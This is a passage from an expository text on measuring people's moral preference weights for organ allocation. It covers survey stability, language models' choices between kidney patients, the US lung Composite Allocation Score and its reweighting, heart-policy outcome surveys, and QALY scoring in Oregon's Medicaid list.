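Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, checked this by asking people to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came back in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the attributes shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The researchers measured stability as the percentage of times a person made their more common choice. This can't fall below 50%, and someone choosing by coin toss would average about 59% over 20 choices.

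In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered at least half of the questions. They were about 99% stable on the three pairs the researchers designed to be easy. On the three difficult pairs, stability averaged between 86% and 88% and ranged from 50% to 100% for individuals. Only five people were perfectly stable on all six pairs. In the smaller study, with 19 people, stability on the most divisive pair was 90%.

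In one of the difficult pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited five years. The second would gain 20 years of life, has no dependants and has waited three years. They also differ in weight and in how many hours they could work. The first patient received 52.9% of all the answers. Because opinion was so evenly split and individuals wavered, a survey held on a single day could easily have put the second patient ahead.

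If someone picks their usual patient 86% of the time, and each answer is independent of the last, two surveys will record different answers 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14), more than the 14% that a stability of 86% might suggest.

On this pair, people took longer when they went against their usual choice (13.7 seconds on average) than when they followed it (9.1 seconds), so hurrying does not seem to explain the changes. The closeness of the decision explains more. Boerstler and colleagues estimated each person's weights and found that, on the difficult pairs, choices were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, with a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores.

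The logit model predicts this for someone whose weights never change. The finding is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a single answer, but a much smaller one for anyone estimating weights from many answers. It does mean that the questions that reveal most about how a person trades one attribute against another also get the least reliable answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also checked whether each person's weights changed between sessions. They fitted a separate weighted sum to each person's choices in each session, then measured how often two sums predicted the same choice. In the larger study, sums from the same person agreed on 82.7% of possible pairs of patients, only slightly more than the 77.7% for sums from different people.

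That comparison makes people look more changeable than they probably are. The sums for different people used all of each person's sessions, while each sum for a single person used only one session of about 60 answers, and estimates from fewer answers vary more. The researchers allowed for this in another test by simulating respondents who applied a fixed list of rules without error. Sums fitted to those respondents' separate sessions agreed 89.3% of the time. The real participants fell 6.6 points short of that, which the researchers take as evidence that people change how they decide. But a person with fixed weights who sometimes wavered on close calls would also fall short of 89.3%, because the simulated respondents never wavered.

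### Changed minds and noisy answers

Some of the same researchers tried to separate the two explanations in a larger study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025). They recruited 1,410 people and analysed the 404 who gave valid answers in at least three of five sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight attributes, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. Depending on the pair, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average. They did so more often when some attributes favoured one patient and some favoured the other.

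The researchers again fitted a weighted sum to each session. They then split people at the midpoint on how steadily they answered the repeated questions, and again on how well their sums from successive sessions agreed. Most people fell on the same side both times, with 147 steady on both measures and 153 unsteady on both.

People in the steady group relied increasingly on whichever attribute mattered most to them. In the unsteady group, the estimated weights shifted a lot between sessions. The paper describes this as a significant change in priorities, but the method itself produces some of it. The measure adds up squared changes between sessions, so it can only rise, and estimating eight weights from 60 inconsistent answers would produce changes even if the true weights stayed the same.

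Instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network for each person on four fifths of that person's answers and tested it on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group than for the steady one. A language model trained on everyone's answers together had a gap of 5 points, but it predicted all groups worse than the individual networks did. Some gap is unavoidable, because even a perfect set of weights can't predict which way a wavering person will answer.

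Better evidence that people's weights really change comes from comparing predictions over time. If people had fixed weights and constant noise, a network trained on one session would predict the next session and the one after equally well. For the unsteady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of the four comparisons. Growing tiredness could have the same effect, so this evidence is suggestive but not conclusive.

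Even if researchers could prove that someone's weights had changed, they would still have to decide which weights to use. Suppose a person's weights match the first committee member's in one session, which puts patient B first, and the second member's in the next, which puts patient A first. If the person changed their mind after thinking harder about dependants, the later weights seem right and A should get the organ. If they had grown tired and focused on one attribute to finish sooner, the earlier weights are better and B should get it. *Moral Change or Noise?* concludes that researchers cannot tell these cases apart from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

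### Twenty people explain themselves

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) did ask for reasons, interviewing 20 members of the American public. Each person discussed which attributes should count, then talked through three choices between patients. Two of these were difficult pairs from the repeated survey, and they divided the interviewees too, 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

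Some people's reasoning resembled an additive score. One person counted three points in favour of one patient and two in favour of the other, then gave extra weight to dependants and years of life. When the interviewers described five ways of deciding, many people said that weighing the attributes and adding them up came closest to their own. But they could say only which attributes weighed more, not by how much.

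Ten of the 20 people interviewed applied thresholds to an attribute's value or otherwise interpreted it rather than using the raw number. Some gave weight to having dependants but no extra weight to having two instead of one. Others counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for 5 to 10 years on average. Four people changed their opinion about an attribute while discussing it, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

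Keswani and colleagues conclude that the usual linear models are hard to justify for moral decisions, and that each person needs their own model. The case against additive scores is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because an additive score can represent several of the habits they describe. A scorer can give "one dependant" and "two or more" the same value, or give zero points to every waiting time below five years. These habits rule out multiplying the raw number by a weight, but the values assigned this way can still be added.

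Another interviewee reported giving waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways. Someone adding up the attributes with fixed weights would have the same impression, because waiting time largely determines which patient scores higher when the other attributes differ little.

Other habits do conflict with a sum. Two people thought that child dependants mattered only when the patient or the children were young. That is an interaction, and the scorer would have to merge the attributes involved. A more serious problem comes from the person who compared years of life first and turned to dependants only if the years were close. This is a looser relative of the lexicographic rule, and it can make preferences circular. Suppose "close" means within five years:

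| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| X | 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16 | 1 |
| Z | 12 | 2 |

X and Y are close on years, so Y comes first because of Y's dependant. Y and Z are also close, and Z comes first. But X would gain eight more years than Z, which is not close, so X comes before Z. No score can produce all three rankings, whether it adds up attributes or rates each patient as a whole. A separate model for the person would also fail if it still gave each patient a single number.

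The interviews are good evidence that people reason in these ways, but they don't show how common each one is. Twenty people recruited online cannot show that half the public uses thresholds, and doctors or kidney patients might reason differently. People's explanations may also be incomplete. In the life-jacket survey, participants' choices only loosely matched what they said was important. Some interviewees also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital.

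### When clever questions stop helping

If people tire or change their minds during long surveys, asking fewer questions would help. Active learning can do this by having a computer use the answers so far to choose the next question. A simple version picks the two patients whose current estimated scores are closest, since an easy choice would reveal little. A Bayesian version tracks how uncertain each estimate is and picks the question that should reduce the uncertainty most.

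Keswani and colleagues compared both methods with randomly chosen questions in their 2024 simulations, using artificial respondents with known preferences. When a respondent's way of deciding was very different from the linear model the computer used, the carefully chosen questions worked no better than random ones. The computer uses its estimates of the respondent's preferences to find close calls. If those estimates come from the wrong kind of model, the chosen pairs may be easy for the respondent, and the survey can end up refining a formula the person doesn't use.

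When a respondent's preferences shifted, the Bayesian version recovered quickly if there were only a few attributes. With many attributes and a drastic shift, both versions performed as badly as asking random questions, or worse, because they had chosen their questions to suit the old preferences.

Wavering on close calls did less harm, and the Bayesian version still learned faster than random questioning. When the weights varied from one question to the next, the Bayesian version kept this advantage only if the variation was small. So it matters a lot in practice whether people who changed their answers in the repeated surveys did so because of noise or because their weights shifted. Until researchers know which, mixing in some random questions and repeating a few old ones seems a sensible precaution.

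### Language models and the same patients

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, gave the same kinds of choices to language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. One experiment used 14 pairs of patients who could differ in age, drinking and number of dependants. Nine of the pairs differed on only one attribute, and each model answered the whole set 60 times.

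The models mostly agreed with people in preferring younger patients and lighter drinkers when nothing else differed. They agreed less about dependants. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependants. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models preferred patients with more, as people did, but disagreed with the human majority when age or drinking also differed. A test that varied one attribute at a time would have missed this last disagreement, because it concerns the size of the weights, not their direction.

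Dickerson and colleagues also used the eight profiles from the kidney-exchange study, and one attribute often dominated the models' choices. The human scores don't show this pattern. Age doesn't always come first, because a 70-year-old who rarely drinks and has no cancer (0.070) ranks above a 30-year-old who drinks heavily and has cancer (0.036). Drinking doesn't always come first either, because the same 70-year-old ranks below a 30-year-old who drinks heavily but has no cancer.

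However, these scores are pooled, so they may hide people who always put one attribute first. A language model that lets one attribute dominate may therefore differ from the group as a whole but still resemble some of the people in it.

Comparing how often human and model answers varied also calls for caution, because many people answered each question once, while each model answered it repeatedly. Over the 14 pairs, 17.3% of human answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2% and 6.2% for eight of the language models. Dickerson and colleagues see this gap as a failure to reflect human disagreement, but a single person asked repeatedly also varies much less than a group does, as the 99% stability on easy pairs showed.

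A low rate of variation would not be strange in one doctor, but it matters more in a program that many hospitals use. A patient turned down by one doctor might be chosen by another with different priorities, while the program would turn down the same kinds of patient everywhere. The researchers found that further training on a small number of human decisions brought the models' choices closer to those of the surveyed group. The models then also reproduce that group's mistakes, including any answers its members would have changed a few days later.

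## Lungs and hearts: weights for patients and weights for outcomes

Freedman and colleagues offered their kidney weights only as a demonstration, but American hospitals already allocate lungs by a weighted sum. Since March 2023, every candidate for a lung transplant has had a Composite Allocation Score of up to 100 points. When a donor's lungs become available, a computer scores the medically suitable candidates, and the one with the most points gets the first offer.

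Before that, the computer sorted candidates into ordered classes, such as people with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles. It used a medical score only to rank people within a class, so the system was largely a lexicographic rule. OPTN's *Request for Feedback*, which argues for points, describes candidates at similar distances from the donor but in different zones. The old rule ranked the candidate in the nearer zone first, however urgent the other candidate's need was.

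### What each attribute can add

The score is a sum over eight attributes, and OPTN's guide expresses each category value as a rating between 0% and 100%. The network changed the weights after a board vote in November 2025:

| Attribute | Weight in the earlier policy | Current weight |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival over one year without a transplant (urgency) | 25 | 23.6111 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6111 |
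| Blood type | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.8889 |
| Has been a living organ donor | 5 | 4.7222 |
| Distance from the donor hospital | 10 | 15 |

The rating for survival after a transplant is a straight line, but the one for urgency is a curve. If d is the number of days in the next year that a candidate can expect to live without a transplant, the urgency rating is:

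(25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A candidate gains about 1 point when expected survival falls from 300 days to 250, but 5.6 points when it falls from 100 days to 50. OPTN chose this curve to magnify differences among the sickest candidates, who may die before they get another offer.

The guide works through three imaginary candidates. (The columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.)

| | Aged 10 | Aged 16 | Aged 69 |
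|---|---|---|---|
| Expected days of life in the next year without a transplant | 247 | 347 | 200 |
| Points for urgency | 1.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| Points for survival after a transplant | 17.6 | 21.3 | 16.4 |
| Points for blood type, antibodies and height | 6.2 | 14.1 | 3.4 |
| Points for being under 18 when listed | 18.9 | 18.9 | 0 |
| Points for having been a living donor | 0 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Points for distance | 14.8 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
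| **Total** | **59.3** | **67.6** | **40.7** |

The 69-year-old is the most urgent candidate but ranks last. With no expected days left and nothing else changed, this candidate's total would rise only to 61.1, still below the 16-year-old's. To overtake the 10-year-old, the 69-year-old would need an expected survival of less than nine days.

Urgency has a larger weight than being under 18, but these three candidates' urgency scores differ by only 3 points, while their age scores differ by 19. This is because every child gets the full age bonus, while only someone close to death gets most of the urgency points. The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to what decides the ranking.

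### From comparisons of attributes to weights

OPTN drew on the analytic hierarchy process, a method the mathematician Thomas Saaty published in 1977. Zilberstein and colleagues reproduce OPTN's description of the exercise, which anyone could join. Participants saw two attributes, such as blood type and distance, and decided which mattered more for ranking candidates, all else being equal.

In Saaty's method, the participant also states how much more important one attribute is, usually on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely more important). Suppose someone says that urgency is twice as important as survival after a transplant and six times as important as distance, and that survival is twice as important as distance. The analyst enters these answers in a matrix, with the reverse comparisons as fractions:

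| | Urgency | Survival | Distance | Geometric mean of the row | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2.29 | 0.61 |
| Survival | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Distance | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.12 |

The geometric mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, so the first row gives ∛(1 × 2 × 6) = 2.29. Dividing each row's mean by the sum of the three means, 3.73, gives the weights. Saaty's procedure uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three attributes.

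The answers are slightly inconsistent. If urgency is twice as important as survival, and survival twice as important as distance, urgency should be four times as important as distance, but the participant said six. In the resulting weights, it is 5.2 times as important. Saaty's consistency ratio, which measures the size of such inconsistencies, is about 0.02 here, well below the usual limit of 0.1. To combine several people's answers, analysts often take the geometric mean for each comparison, so one person's "four times" and another's "a quarter" cancel out.

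The main weakness is that the question "Which matters more, blood type or distance?" gives no range. This encourages people to answer from general convictions, as Monat's studies found they did when they rated importance directly. Someone who thinks distance deserves 15% of the score may be picturing the difference between a donor 100 nautical miles away and one 500 away. On the current scale, that difference is worth only 2 points, because the 15 points cover the whole range from zero to 5,181 miles.

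The comparisons settled only some of the weights. According to Valapour and colleagues, several rounds of preference analysis led to weights of 15% for candidate biology and 20% for patient access, which covers children and past donors (access later rose to 25% in the policy). The lung committee wanted more evidence before fixing the weights for urgency, survival after a transplant, and distance, so Valapour and colleagues simulated different combinations. In every one, deaths on the waiting list fell by 36% to 47% compared with the old system, and they fell further when distance counted for less.

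### Corrections after the launch

The results in practice have been encouraging. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review published in 2026, reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival after transplant. Short candidates, women and some patients with many antibodies seem to have better access. Some of this evidence comes from before-and-after comparisons. For instance, *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist* compares adults listed in the year before the change with those listed in the 19 months after it. Such a comparison can't separate the score's effect from that of anything else that improved at the same time, such as methods of preserving lungs.

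The score also had effects its designers had not expected. OPTN's proposal predicted that fewer lungs would need to travel by air, but *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* reports longer journeys. Patients with blood type O did worse at first. They can receive only type O lungs, which patients of every other type can use too. Neeraj Sinha explains in a public comment on the policy that the new score had removed the priority for candidates with the same blood type as the donor, and that the simulations had underestimated the effect. A correction in September 2023 raised the points for type O to 5, and transplant rates improved.

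The current blood-type scale gives type O patients the full rating of 100%, although they are incompatible with only half of donors. If OPTN put that 50% directly into the formula, without rescaling the results to give type O 100%, their rating would be 17%. The attribute would still have a weight of 4.7222, but no patient could earn more than 0.8 points from it.

The weights changed because organ coordinators were increasingly offering lungs out of the order set by the score. In its *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees OPTN, links this increase to the introduction of the score. In November 2025, OPTN's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight of distance from 10 to 15 and cut each of the other weights by one eighteenth. The new weights are in effect, and HRSA (2026) invited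 public comments on them until July 3.

Cutting the other seven attributes' weights by the same percentage preserves the trade-offs among them but changes how each trades off against distance. Urgency used to count 2.5 times as much as distance and now counts about 1.6 times as much. A candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scores 9 points less for distance than one 400 nautical miles away. If the two are otherwise alike and the nearer one can expect to live 300 days, the farther one must have an expected survival of about 94 days or less to score at least as high.

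The lung committee's members unanimously opposed the change. According to the Lung Transplant Foundation's *An Urgent Advocacy Update on Lung Allocation Changes*, they feared more deaths among the most urgent candidates. In a letter from patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) argues that out-of-sequence offers had already largely stopped being a problem. Sinha would prefer to reverse the change, but suggests that if distance must have 5 more points, all 5 should come from the 20 points for children.

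HRSA expects shorter journeys and better compliance, though it says the change will not end out-of-sequence offers. If coordinators skip candidates because of distance, ranking nearby candidates higher should reduce skipping. But the weights then reflect both what stakeholders think matters and which rankings coordinators will follow. Given the committee's objection and the earlier simulations, the case for an emergency change looks weak unless the problem was still growing.

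The dispute has also delayed scores of this kind for other organs. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency told OPTN to pause work on them until it had dealt with the problem. OPTN therefore still allocates hearts by ordered tiers, 68 of them for adults, based mostly on medical status, blood type and distance. A small difference in distance can move a patient down several tiers. A patient in the most urgent status can be in the first tier at 490 nautical miles from the donor but drop to the seventh at 510, behind people two statuses less urgent who live within 250 miles.

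HealthDay's *U.S. Candidate Risk Score Prioritizes Sicker Heart Transplant Candidates* (2026) describes a proposed urgency score that uses five laboratory measurements and four treatment devices to predict who will die without a transplant. In a test on past donors, the candidate it ranked first had a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the current system. The score finds sicker patients, but people still have to decide how much weight to give urgency relative to survival after the transplant.

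### Asking about results instead of patients

Zilberstein and colleagues think the usual surveys ask the wrong question, because a rule for ranking patients is a means to the results people care about, such as fewer deaths. Few people can predict how 5 extra points for blood type would affect deaths across the country. So the researchers ask people to choose between the results of two policies, then use a computer to find a policy that delivers the results those people prefer. The lung committee had done something similar informally when it asked for simulations before setting the disputed weights.

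The heart study uses six outcomes. The table shows one of its questions, with the respondents' average weights and the range over which each weight applies. The last column gives the difference between the options, divided by the range and multiplied by the weight.

| Outcome | Range | Average weight | Option A | Option B | Adds to B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 5 to 22 | 0.37 | 9.7 | 10.4 | 0.015 |
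| One-year survival of listed patients who get no transplant | 50% to 100% | 0.28 | 53.5% | 67.4% | 0.078 |
| Share of patients who get a transplant within a year | 40% to 100% | 0.12 | 77.1% | 75.2% | −0.004 |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 20% to 80% | 0.09 | 62.6% | 57.2% | −0.008 |
| Transplant rate of patients who are hard to match | 20% to 80% | 0.10 | 26.0% | 26.8% | 0.001 |
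| Miles travelled per donor heart | 1,000 to 0 | 0.04 | 854 | 805 | 0.002 |

With the average weights, B wins by 0.084, almost entirely because more people survive on the waiting list. The weights also imply that one more year of life per donor heart is worth about 4 percentage points of waiting-list survival.

The program chooses its questions in two phases. It starts with every set of weights that sums to 1. If a respondent prefers profile B to profile A, the program discards the weights under which A would score higher. It then picks two profiles that tie under a central estimate of the remaining weights, so that either answer rules out a large share of them. This works well at first but can stall, so after at most 30 questions the program switches to a method that is guaranteed to finish. It asks the respondent to compare a sample of profiles, puts them in order, and uses that order to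 eliminate other profiles without asking about them.

Twenty-six people finished, answering an average of 39.8 questions each. Another 22 gave up after an average of 8.3 questions, and the researchers left them out. Respondents could also say that two options were too close to call.

### How well the sum predicted answers

Each person who finished then answered ten more randomly chosen questions. The weighted sum matched 75.8% of these answers, or 80% when "too close to call" answers were excluded. The paper also gives figures as high as 93.6%, but these count a prediction as correct even if the option the person rejected scored up to 0.1 higher. B's lead of 0.084 in the example falls within that margin, so for someone with the average weights, the prediction would have counted as correct whether they chose A or B.

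The researchers also tested whether language models could do better than the weighted sum by reading people's explanations. For the 13 respondents who had written explanations, the sum matched 82.3% of their 130 answers and the best language-model method matched 79.2%, a difference of four answers. Language models did better when they also received the person's estimated weights than when they had only the answers and explanations.

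Zilberstein and colleagues take this as support for a linear model. It does suggest that the explanations held little extra information that these programs could use. But it's a weaker test than the one on the Moral Machine, where a neural network trained on millions of decisions could reveal patterns that a weighted sum had missed. Here, a language model had to detect any such pattern from a few dozen answers.

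### Why unrestricted preferences cost too many questions

The other argument for a sum comes from a proof by Zilberstein and colleagues. They showed that if researchers know only that more is better, the number of questions they need to ask can grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

The proof uses imaginary policies that do equally well on exactly half the outcomes and score zero on the others. No policy is at least as good as another on every outcome, so someone who prefers more to less could still approve of any collection of them. To find the best policy for two such people, the program has to find one that both approve of, if there is one. In the worst case, by a known theorem, this takes information proportional to the number of policies. There are 20 policies with six outcomes, 252 with ten and 184,756 with twenty. A question with three possible answers provides at most 1.58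 bits of information, so the number of questions has to grow at the same exponential rate as the number of policies.

The theorem is a good reason to assume some structure, but not a weighted sum in particular. It assumes that we need the exact best policy and that people's approval is all or nothing. Real preferences are probably smoother, and an approximate answer might be good enough. The heart study also has only six outcomes, which form 15 pairs, so a model with a weight for each outcome and an interaction for each pair would need 21 numbers. Estimating them might take more questions than volunteers will tolerate, but the number needed is nowhere near exponential.

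### The simulated heart policy

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the 26 sets of weights and used the result as the goal for a new policy. Using real records from January to March 2019, they calculated which transplants would have been best if all the donors and patients had been known in advance. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices without information about future arrivals. The new policy still ranks patients by a score, the predicted years of life gained plus a correction from the network, but nobody has to choose weights for their traits.

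They tested it on records from April to December 2019, along with the current policy and a simple "greedy" rule that gives each heart to the patient predicted to gain the most years.

| | Current policy | Greedy rule | New policy | Perfect foresight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained per donor heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
| One-year survival without a transplant | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
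| Transplant within a year | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged communities | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per donor heart | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Score with the average weights | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
| Share of the best possible score | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

The comparison of 0.95 with 0.66 favours the new policy by design, because the researchers graded it with the weights they had trained it to satisfy, and nobody designed the current policy for those weights.

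These shares also depend on an arbitrary zero, because the scores lie on an interval scale. If the researchers had measured waiting-list survival from 80% instead of 50%, without changing the value of each percentage point, every score would drop by 0.168. The current policy would reach 0.47 of the best possible score and the new one 0.92, although no preference or outcome had changed. The new policy closes 84% of the gap between the current policy and perfect foresight, and the greedy rule closes 77%. These two percentages don't depend on where the zero is set.

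The new policy is better than the current one on every outcome except distance. If the other five weights kept their proportions, distance would need more than half of the total weight before the current policy scored higher. So the small sample of 26 respondents could be quite unrepresentative without changing which policy scores higher.

The weights matter much more for the choice between the new policy and the greedy rule. The new policy scores higher mainly because it gives more transplants to the two disadvantaged groups. If those groups had no weight, the greedy rule would score slightly higher. The survey sample is therefore a problem. The researchers recruited through academic communities, 14 of the 26 respondents had doctorates, and almost half of those who started did not finish. The weights for hard-to-match patients also varied a lot between people, with a standard deviation of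 0.16 around an average of 0.10. Feffer and colleagues showed that averaging can give a minority less than its share of influence.

A larger concern is the years of life gained, which account for about 90% of the new policy's improvement over the current one. These years are predictions from statistical models, and the policy uses such predictions to choose patients. It will tend to pick people whose benefit the models overestimate, and the simulation counts the overestimates as gains. The true improvement is therefore probably smaller than the simulated increase from 4.53 to 10.10, but the simulation can't show by how much.

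The simulation also replays the histories of patients and donors under a new rule, but doctors who knew the rule might list different patients or list them earlier. The designers of the lung score also simulated it first, but they did not foresee the longer journeys or the full harm to patients with blood type O. A trial alongside the current system, with the predictions checked against what happens to real patients, would be much stronger evidence.

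### Why a sum might suit outcomes better

A weighted sum may describe preferences about a system's results better than preferences about individual patients. This is only a hypothesis, because respondents in the heart study did not also choose between patients.

One reason to expect this is that many interactions arise because a trait's importance depends on the rest of a patient's circumstances. For two of the kidney interviewees, for example, a patient's age changed how much having child dependants mattered. A national transplant rate averages over thousands of patients, so details like these mostly disappear. People may also follow strict rules about individuals, such as never passing over a child, that they would not apply to a small change in a percentage.

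There is a mathematical reason too. A smooth curve is almost straight over a short stretch, so a sum can approximate many kinds of preference when the policies are similar. Across the four simulated rules, for example, waiting-list survival differs by only 0.3 percentage points. But this doesn't explain why a sum should fit the survey, where survival could range from 50% to 100%.

Preferences about outcomes can interact as well. Suppose someone wants more transplants in disadvantaged communities only while the transplant rate there is below the overall rate. That person might give up half a year of life per donor heart to raise the communities' rate from 55% to 65% when the overall rate is 75%, but refuse the same trade when the overall rate is 50%. No weighted sum of the six outcomes can represent both choices.

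Some people also care about how a policy achieves its results. The lung score gives 4.7 points to candidates who once donated an organ, and many people would think these donors are owed priority whatever the effect on survival. None of the six heart outcomes covers past donation. Age isn't on the list either, yet a policy aimed at years of life gained will often favour younger patients. A respondent who objects to ranking people by age could help create such a ranking without being asked about it.

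Researchers could test the hypothesis by asking the same people questions about patients and about outcomes, then fitting a weighted sum and a more flexible model to each set of answers. The hypothesis would gain support if the flexible model improved predictions much more for patients than for outcomes. Researchers could also show respondents which patients would gain or lose a transplant under the policy their weights produce, and ask whether they still want that policy.

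## Health-state values and the Oregon priority list

The people in the heart study compared the results of different rules for allocating one organ. A public health service also has to compare treatments for different illnesses, such as a hip replacement that relieves pain and a cancer drug that adds a few months of life. Many use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which equals one year in full health. A year in worse health usually counts as a fraction of a QALY, and researchers work out the fraction by asking the public.

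### From five answers to one number

The EQ-5D, one of the most widely used questionnaires for this purpose, describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. In the newer version, the EQ-5D-5L, patients choose one of five levels on each dimension, so there are 3,125 possible states. A value set gives every state a number, with full health at 1 and death at 0.

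The numbers come mainly from the time trade-off task. A respondent imagines living for ten years in some state and then dying, and says how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is six, the state has a value of 6 / 10 = 0.6. If the respondent considers the state worse than dying immediately, the interviewer adds ten years in full health before the ten years in that state. A respondent who then judges seven years in full health to be just as good as the whole twenty gives the state a value of (7 − 10) / 10 = −0.3.

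Each of the 996 people in England surveyed by Devlin, Shah and colleagues (2017), in *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, did ten of these trade-offs and made seven choices between pairs of states. The researchers fitted a model with 20 numbers, one for every level below "no problems" on each dimension. A state's value is 1 minus the numbers for its problems. For someone who uses a wheelchair, the calculation might be:

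| Dimension | Level | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Mobility | Unable to walk about | 0.274 |
| Self-care | No problems | 0 |
| Usual activities | Slight problems | 0.050 |
| Pain or discomfort | Slight | 0.063 |
| Anxiety or depression | None | 0 |
| **Value of the state** | | **1 − 0.387 = 0.613** |

A treatment that saves this person's life for 20 years adds 20 × 0.613 = 12.3 QALYs. A treatment that only relieves the slight pain for 20 years adds 20 × 0.063 = 1.3. (Analysts usually give later years less weight, which these figures ignore.)

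Because zero stands for death, analysts can add these values across people, which they could not do with the hospital committee's scores. But the scale also allows negative values. The state with the worst level on every dimension has a value of −0.285, so saving someone in that state for ten years counts as a loss of 2.85 QALYs. Devlin and colleagues rate 5.1% of states as worse than death, compared with more than a third in the older value set for the three-level questionnaire. Much of this difference probably comes from how researchers asked the questions.

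### Multiplying instead of adding

The Health Utilities Index Mark 3, a questionnaire, combines eight dimensions into a score with a multiplicative formula. According to *Cross-sectional validation of the PROMIS-Preference scoring system*, its values come from standard gambles answered by adults in Hamilton, Ontario. In a standard gamble, the respondent chooses between living with a condition for certain and taking a chance on something better or worse. If the respondent is indifferent between the condition and a gamble with an 80% chance of full health and a 20% chance of death, the condition gets a value of 0.8.

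The formula is:

u = 1.371 × (b₁ × b₂ × … × b₈) − 0.371

Each b is 1 if the person has no problem on that dimension and lower if they do. The lowest possible b is 0.58 for walking, 0.55 for pain and 0.46 for emotion. A person who cannot walk but has no other problem therefore scores 1.371 × 0.58 − 0.371 = 0.42, a loss of 0.58 from full health. The table compares the formula's scores with those found by subtracting from 1 the loss each problem would cause by itself.

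| Dimensions at their worst level | Multiplying | Adding the separate losses |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Walking and pain | 0.07 | −0.19 |
| Walking, pain and emotion | −0.17 | −0.93 |
| All eight | −0.36 | −3.84 |

An additive score requires only preferential independence and some technical conditions to rank health states. QALYs require more, because analysts multiply the values by years and average the results over possible outcomes, weighted by probability. For gambles, the extra condition is additive independence, under which preferences depend only on the probability of each health problem, not on which problems occur together.

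Suppose one coin toss leaves a person either in full health or with both severe pain and no ability to walk. Another leaves the person with only one of these problems, and the toss decides which. Both tosses carry a 50% chance of each problem, so the average under an additive score must be the same for both. The Health Utilities Index gives the first an average of 0.53 and the second 0.40. Its formula relies on a weaker assumption than an additive score does, which is that people's preferences between gambles on some dimensions don't depend on the levels at which the others are fixed.

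The EQ-5D avoids totals like −3.84 because researchers fit its numbers to whole health states, which makes the amount subtracted for each problem smaller. But it subtracts the same amount for pain whether or not a person has other problems, so that amount may be too small for pain alone and too large for pain combined with other problems.

Multiplying puts people with several disabilities at a disadvantage, because relieving one problem raises their score less. In the Health Utilities Index, relieving the worst pain adds 0.62 to the score of someone with no other problem, but only 0.16 for someone who also cannot walk and is at the worst level of unhappiness. With Devlin and colleagues' numbers, relieving extreme pain adds 0.335 for either person.

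### Oregon's first list

In 1989 Oregon passed a law to extend Medicaid, the American public insurance for poor people, to every legal resident below the federal poverty line. To afford this, the state would cover fewer treatments. An eleven-member commission would rank pairs, each made up of a condition and a treatment for it, and the legislature would fund the list from the top until the money ran out.

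Terdal (2024), in *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, sent Oregon legislators several documents about what followed. One is a 1992 evaluation by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), an agency that advised Congress. It gives the formula behind the commission's first draft list, from May 1990:

C / (NB × D)

C is the cost of treatment, NB is the net benefit to the patient's quality of life, and D is the number of years the benefit lasts. The result is the cost per QALY, and treatments with a lower cost per QALY ranked higher on the list.

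To calculate the net benefit, doctors estimated how patients would be doing after five years, with and without treatment. The commission valued those results using a telephone survey in which 1,001 Oregonians rated symptoms and limitations from 0 ("as bad as death") to 100 (good health). The survey was based on a Californian scale that also subtracts an amount for each problem. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to OTA's evaluation, gives the example of a person who has a cough, spends most of the day in bed and cannot work. On the Californian scale, that person scores 1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605.

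OTA illustrates the formula with ear surgery for children with chronic ear infections. Doctors expected 91% of treated children to be in perfect health after five years, compared with 50% of untreated ones. Weighting the other outcomes by the survey's ratings gave a net benefit of 0.241. The surgery cost $1,500 and the benefit was assumed to last 69 years, so one QALY cost $1,500 / (0.241 × 69) = $90.20. This assumes that the difference expected at five years would last into the patient's seventies, which seems doubtful for an ear infection.

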